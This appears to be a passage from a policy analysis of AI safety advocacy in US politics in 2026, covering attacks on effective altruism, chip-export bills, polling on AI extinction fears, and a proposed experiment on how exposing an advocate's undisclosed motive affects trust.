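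The vote is good evidence that accusing a bill's supporters of a secret agenda doesn't necessarily lose the bill votes, at least when the accusation is easy to disprove. Members could see that the chairman was a Republican. They also had the security case from Matt Pottinger, a senior adviser on Asia in Trump's first White House, who didn't need AI safety groups to make it. He told a congressional hearing that the H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

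The vote is weaker evidence of how a bill would fare if its support came mainly from the research of one group whose undisclosed motive had been exposed, because Mast chaired the committee that voted, several other committee chairs had cosponsored his bill, and limits on chip exports to China had been popular in both parties for years.

### Open warnings and charges of a hidden agenda

In September 2026, the people the Trump administration attacked were saying openly that AI might kill everyone. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a series of posts that drew 173 million views, and Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for ways to slow the most advanced work. The administration responded within a week. Scribner reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the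 push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump told Huang that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published on 14 September, Shyam Sankar (2026), an executive at Palantir, which sells software to the military, describes effective altruism as the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety. He compares its believers to Lenin's vanguard, a small group convinced that it alone knows where history is going and has the right to make others comply.

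"Unseen" was the wrong word for the extinction concern, which had just been stated openly to an enormous audience. Coxon and Amodei were not using arguments about China to hide that concern, so opponents could not expose it as an ulterior motive. They alleged other motives instead, such as a secret ideology, left-wing politics or a wish to shut out competitors. An advocate who states her extinction concern at the start can't be caught hiding it, but she can still be accused of hiding something else.

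Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who was spreading these charges. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts that were pushing the story, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a doomer cult and tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had circulated before but rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups backed by the AI industry. Some belonged to commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left.

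Johnston, writing for Model Republic, is not neutral. He thinks the accusers have "less-than-pure motives" and that their accusation applies to them as much as to their targets. He also accepts that AI safety has many well-funded groups of its own and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. He chose accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so their posts show who was loudest but not how many people agreed or changed their minds.

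In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers a related charge, that AI companies' warnings were a trick to raise their share prices or to win rules that would shut out rivals. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that more than half of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, as Amodei did in a 62-page recorded debate in 2013. He also thinks these plots would be very stupid business strategies.

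His second reply is the most useful one for the analyst. An old record of worrying about extinction shows that the worry is sincere and wasn't invented for profit, but it also shows that the worry came before the security argument. An aide who had just heard Amodei's security case for chip controls could find the 2013 debate and conclude that China was never the whole reason. The debate is public and Amodei never hid his concern, which is probably why no newspaper has treated it as a scandal.

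Public concern about AI rose during these weeks, and Forlini asks whether officials were giving effective altruism its biggest platform yet. The attacks probably didn't cause the rise, since Coxon's posts, the companies' own warnings and weeks of news coverage came at the same time.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Transformer, a publication about AI, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few races, that the industry's campaign groups had done badly, and that groups favouring AI safety had done well. Candidates could evidently still win with safety groups' support after two months of attacks on effective altruism. But the Democrats won widely, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and their voters were the least likely to believe the Trump administration. The result is therefore weak evidence about the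 Republicans whom security arguments are meant to reach.

### Would anyone fall for "AI security"?

Leicht published his prediction in February 2025, when the phrase "AI safety" had become unwelcome in Washington and some advocates hoped to continue their work under the name "AI security". He imagined Paulus, head of AI security, asking Congress to limit freely downloadable AI models and warning about loss of control. People would quickly notice his resemblance to Saulus, head of AI safety, who had been asking for the same things for years. They would ask what had changed, and he couldn't tell them that he had switched to the word "security" because Republicans like it.

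Leicht conceded that a new name might eventually catch on, but he mainly argued that a new name works only after a change in substance. He asked which of their 2023 proposals safety advocates were willing to give up. In his view, adding export controls to those proposals had not removed the movement's political baggage.

Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain were both recasting AI safety as mainly a security matter. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* attributes the change to policymakers increasingly seeing technology as a form of national power, and to some people having come to associate "safety" with emotional harm, a partisan subject.

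The requests that followed met with very different results.

| Request | What opponents or reporters pointed to | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the federal AI Safety Institute | Its origins under Biden | The Trump administration kept it under a new name and mission |
| Put American buyers of chips first (GAIN AI Act) | "Doomers", and a Horizon fellow in the sponsor's office | The Senate passed it, then negotiators dropped it |
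| Let Congress block chip exports (AI OVERWATCH Act) | "Never-Trumpers", former Biden staff and Amodei | A House committee approved it 42–2 |
| Slow the most advanced AI work | Effective altruism | Trump rejected an international slowdown |

Leicht correctly predicted that people would look into the advocates' connections. The *Washington Examiner* traced a fellow to Banks's office within months of the bill's introduction, and Cruz's staff had already compiled a list of RAND's connections. It is less clear that he was right that being recognized would ruin them, since Carson's group kept its place on Mast's list and more sponsors joined GAIN after Nvidia had called its supporters doomers.

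The chip bills don't really test his prediction, because they were part of what China hawks already wanted and nobody needed to be fooled into supporting them. Paulus would be asking for something hawks did not want, and no vote since 2023 cleanly fits that description. The request to slow down comes closest in substance, but its supporters gave extinction as the reason, so there was no relabelling.

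The AI Safety Institute is a better example for Leicht's argument. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked for it to have a larger role in countering Chinese AI (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, plans a bill to make its work permanent. He was one of the six lawmakers who had complained in 2023 about secrecy in AI safety grants. The institute gained a new mission and a new patron along with its new name, which is the change in substance that Leicht said had to come first.

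The administration that attacked effective altruists has also acted on AI dangers. In June 2026 it barred foreign governments from Anthropic's most advanced models, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes. In August, a few weeks before the Pentagon's post, it showed companies a framework for assessing the safety of new models, according to Gizmodo. Its officials evidently could reject the people who warn about AI and still adopt some of their recommendations. An advocate who cared only about the policy might accept that, but one who hoped to be heard on the next policy would have more reason to worry.

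### What officials have said about trust

The most informative comment from a legislator came in November 2023 from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. At a film screening on Capitol Hill, an advocate from the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns of extinction, urged him to restrict freely available AI models. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes him as noncommittal. He said of people who talk about existential threats, "I believe that they believe what they're saying." But he wasn't sure they were right, and he wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

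Lieu reacted much like the students who heard the mayoral candidate with environmental ties. He thought the advocates were sincere but gave their argument less weight because they seemed to care about only one thing. However, they had been open with him, so he had no reason to resent them for hiding anything.

Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that officials had been tracking AI risks on their own for years, and that it was wrong to think they were "somehow being duped" by effective altruists. Few former officials would say that they had been duped. Beall also later warned Congress about superintelligence himself, so his opinion doesn't show how someone who disliked the extinction concern would react to learning of it.

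Other comments suggest that advocates' requests mattered more than their undisclosed motives. The economist Robin Hanson had heard that effective altruists were struggling in Washington because they seemed arrogant and wanted enormous changes, when visitors normally ask for "modest, concrete things". An anonymous researcher told Politico that frightening claims impress a policymaker for two meetings and are then forgotten unless the visitor proposes something the policymaker can do. By that standard, the analyst's chip bill is a good request, and a treaty on superintelligence would be a difficult one even for an advocate with a spotless record.

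One clear sign of spillover comes from Roel Dobbe, a researcher in the Netherlands who studies the safety of engineered systems. He told Politico that he no longer wanted to call his work "AI safety" because effective altruists had made it "a tainted word". Dobbe was not a member of the movement and had nothing to disclose. However, he was reacting to a reputation that had built up over years, not to a single exposure.

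Silence from everyone else is hard to interpret. An aide who stops trusting an advocate has no reason to announce it. He declines the next meeting, or attends and ignores what he hears, and neither the advocate nor a reporter can tell whether the cause was a newspaper story, a change in his boss's priorities or a full calendar.

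## Polls and message tests on AI risk

If a newspaper prints the analyst's memo, its readers learn that she fears AI could end humanity and that she hid this from the people she was lobbying. Either could bother them. Readers who find the fear reasonable could resent only the concealment. She would have lost the readers who find it absurd even sooner if she had been open.

Most experiments on exposing hidden motives concern motives that people already dislike or distrust, such as an oil company's interest in weaker wetland rules. Polls can show what people think of the motive in this case, the fear that AI could cause human extinction. By September 2026 most Americans shared that fear to some degree, though few seem to have ranked it among their top concerns.

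### How many people share the fear

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

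Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 60% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters, a smaller gap than that month's politics would suggest. A Republican voter who reads the analyst's memo is therefore more likely than not to share some of her worry.

In other September polls, Quinnipiac University Poll asked about fears for human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritize (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

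| Subject of the question | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher | Politico |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Which is more worrying, people using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm by themselves | 52% said people, 33% said AI agents | Quinnipiac University Poll |
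| Government keeping AI under human control | About 80% said extremely or very important | AP-NORC |
| Government competing with China on AI | Slightly under half said extremely or very important | AP-NORC |

The analyst talked about China because she thought listeners cared about it, but in the last two rows the public gives a higher priority to something much closer to her unstated worry. However, she was briefing a congressional aide, not the public, and respondents may have taken "competing with China" to mean trade more than missiles. The argument about terrorists seems to fit public opinion better, since more people worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

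Small changes in a question can change these numbers a lot. Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing development, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it for the benefits. Respondents preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

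That difference matters because the analyst's memo is about a halt, and many readers who agree that AI is dangerous would still think a halt goes too far. Trump voters favoured a pause over carrying on by only 44% to 40%, so a memo about halting AI would divide them more than one about the danger.

### Believing a warning and acting on it

Someone can tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity and never think about it again. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which warnings would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

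Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the messages, selected at random, and chose the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, alongside different alternatives. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well and varied least. The extinction messages scored lowest, ranking last or second to last in most groups and only fourth of six even among people aged 18 to 24.

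Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the closest in the test to a security argument, drew modest interest overall but appealed particularly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This gives some support to the approach of using security arguments with conservatives. People may believe in both the security and extinction risks but find one a better reason to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction did badly: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. The researchers draw these explanations from work on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

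The test only compares messages with each other, so an extinction message that came last could still have persuaded people more than no message at all. With three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can also lower the average for the whole theme, as happened to mental health with a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. Respondents only said what they found compelling, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything.

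The study was also almost a year old when Politico's poll came out, and much had happened in AI by then. But AI still seemed to be a low priority in September 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores commissioned the poll. Bores had lost a race for Congress in which he was a top target of the AI industry, so he presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes the low ranking more believable than a high one would have been.

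Voters who rank AI thirteenth are unlikely to punish a member of Congress for having listened to the analyst, and equally unlikely to defend her because they agree with her about extinction. The aide can also see that 86% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Being linked to someone who worries about AI safety carries little electoral danger for his boss, so the aide can react to the memo according to his own view of the analyst.

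*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also recommends a plan similar to the analyst's. It would mobilise people around jobs, children and relationships, then use the resulting pressure to win audits, safety testing and liability rules that could also reduce catastrophic risks. The plan is public, so nobody can expose it, but a technology company could still quote it at a hearing on a child-safety bill, much as lawyers in Dover used the Wedge Document against people who had never read it. The study warns that opponents might portray such campaigns as moral panic.

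### Sincere but not trusted

About half of the respondents to Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The polls questioned different people, but their results are compatible, because someone can think that Dario Amodei believes his warnings and still not trust him to run a company safely.

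The analyst might do better on both counts because she has no product to advertise, or worse because nobody has heard of her. There seem to be no comparable figures available for trust in AI safety groups, and no breakdown by party of who thinks the warnings are hype.

There is slightly more evidence about effective altruism, most of it old. Surveys that only ask whether people have heard of the movement overestimate awareness, because some respondents claim to recognise any plausible phrase. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* reports that the estimate fell to 3% when researchers checked whether people had really heard of it or had a basic idea of what it meant, and to about 1% with stricter checks. Polling between May 2022 and October 2023 showed no dramatic increase in awareness, even though Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed during that period.

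If those figures had still held in 2026, a headline calling the analyst an effective altruist would have meant nothing to about 97 readers in 100. The Trump administration's attacks may have made the term better known. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* points out that even inflated answers can be useful for comparing terms. A pollster could therefore repeat the question with the same list of terms and see whether effective altruism ranked higher.

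The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch effective altruism, thinks the movement has nothing to fear from the attention. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, cites *The Economist* for the claim that a majority of people familiar with its tenets support it. Those people are an unusual and probably small group. If 3% of adults know what effective altruism is, a poll of 2,000 would include about 60 of them, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. People who learned of the movement from a Pentagon post may also feel differently about it than those who read about it in a book on malaria nets.

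Most Trump voters see some risk that AI could destroy humanity, while officials they support describe effective altruism as dangerous. A Republican reader may therefore agree with the analyst if the newspaper reports that she fears extinction, but may be less sympathetic if the headline is about her donors.

### Did the September attacks change anyone's mind?

Politico's poll can't show that anti-AI sentiment had grown since the administration began its campaign, though Forlini took the 63% figure as a sign that it had. A single poll can't measure change, and Public First did its interviews in the same few days that the attacks were getting under way.

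Earlier polls suggest that the fear was already widespread. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from 2023 to 2025 in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the polls give no reason to think that belief in the danger suddenly became common in September 2026.

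Quinnipiac's polling is more useful because it repeated a question. In the poll it released on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March. The resignation from Anthropic, the companies' calls for a slowdown and the first attacks all happened between the two polls. But people may have become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

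Later polls show no sign that the attacks made Americans feel better about AI. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that majorities saw risks and fewer people saw benefits. The following month, Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five high-quality surveys. All five found more negative than positive views, although the size of the gap depended on the wording. In Pew's survey, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option.

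The attacks could still have damaged trust in AI safety groups without changing how much people fear AI. Participants in the front-group experiment similarly distrusted the groups but didn't change their minds much about the regulations. The attacks could also have lowered concern about AI among loyal Republicans while the companies' warnings raised it among everyone else.

Republican opinion in particular seemed unsettled. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15–16 September, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, while 18% put innovation first. 40% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. The results sheet lists neither a pollster nor a sponsor, so these figures deserve less weight than the others. If they are roughly right, many Republicans had not yet taken their view of AI from their president,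 and a well-publicised memo might still have influenced them in either direction.

### An hour of open argument

The message test presented extinction one sentence at a time, whereas an audience at Harvard spent an hour on it in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in his book, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a member of the physics department who had collected counterarguments from colleagues. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

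Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience the same questions before and after the event. One question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

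Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The changes depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

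| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who had heard the least about the subject were the easiest to persuade, and none of them reacted against the argument. An aide who has never considered superintelligence might respond similarly to an argument made openly. The small drop among experts came from only two people, so it may mean nothing.

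These results call for caution for several reasons. People who spend an evening at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already in the range around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were bored or annoyed. The study had no comparison group, and the second survey came right after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree.

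The survey measured belief in the risk, not trust in Soares or willingness to act. Still, it makes the message test look less discouraging for advocates who want to be open. A one-line message about extinction may test worse than one about jobs, but the same concern may persuade someone who has time to hear the reasons and raise objections. The analyst had half an hour with the aide, so their conversation was much closer to the Harvard event than to a one-line message.

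Advocates' accounts of frank conversations with legislators suggest the same thing. Soares, for example, describes an elected official who turned out to be more worried than his dinner guests. But these accounts are weaker evidence than even a small survey, because advocates choose whom to be frank with and have more reason to write about legislators who agreed than about those who lost interest.

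### An experiment on the analyst's case

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react when they learn that a concern about extinction lies behind an advocate's security argument. A survey company could run one in a couple of months. Researchers would first ask participants about their party, their view of AI risk and whether they had heard of effective altruism. A week later they would randomly assign each person to one of six groups.

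| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An article about something else | An unrelated news story |
| 2 | The analyst's security briefing on chip tracking | An unrelated news story |
| 3 | The same briefing, opening with her extinction concern | An unrelated news story |
| 4 | The security briefing | A news story quoting her memo |
| 5 | The security briefing | A news story revealing that a maker of chip-tracking devices pays her |
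| 6 | The security briefing | A news story in which a chip company calls her a doomer, with no memo |

Everyone would then rate their support for the bill from 0 to 100. Groups 2 to 6 would also rate the analyst's expertise, honesty and bias separately.

The difference between groups 2 and 3 would show how much the motive hurts her when she is open about it. Group 4 would show how much more it hurts her when a reporter reveals it. If group 4 supported the bill less than group 1, which never read the briefing, that would be a boomerang effect. Group 5 would show whether people forgive an unselfish motive more easily than a paid one, and group 6 would show whether a documented exposure has a different effect from an accusation alone.

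Four weeks later, the participants would read a case for a treaty on superintelligence. A random half would see the analyst named as its author, and the rest would see a colleague from another group who has always talked openly about extinction. If people from group 4 trusted the colleague less than people from group 2 did, the analyst's exposure would have reduced trust in someone who had hidden nothing.

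With about 400 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. If a quarter dropped out before the second stage, researchers would need to start with about 530 per group, or 3,200 altogether. Splitting the second stage between two authors would leave about 200 people per group for each author, enough to detect a difference of about 0.28. Any loss from being candid could easily be smaller than that. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between groups 2 and 3 would require nearly 1,600 people in each, so it would make sense to assign more of the sample to those two groups.

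Aides would be much harder to recruit than the public. A study of only groups 3 and 4, with 60 aides in each, could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. It would detect a loss as large as the one in the front-group experiment but might miss a smaller one. The researchers would also have to tell the aides afterwards that the analyst and her memo were invented, preferably before any of them repeated the story to colleagues.

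Advocacy groups could use their real meetings to test how offices respond to openness about extinction concerns. Before each first meeting with an office, they would toss a coin to decide whether to mention extinction, answer honestly if anyone asked, and record whether the office agreed to meet again. Detecting a drop in second meetings from 50% to 30% would take nearly 200 offices, so several groups would probably have to pool their results. The trial would measure the effect of volunteering the concern, but it could capture the effect of exposure only if a group's undisclosed motive became public during the trial.
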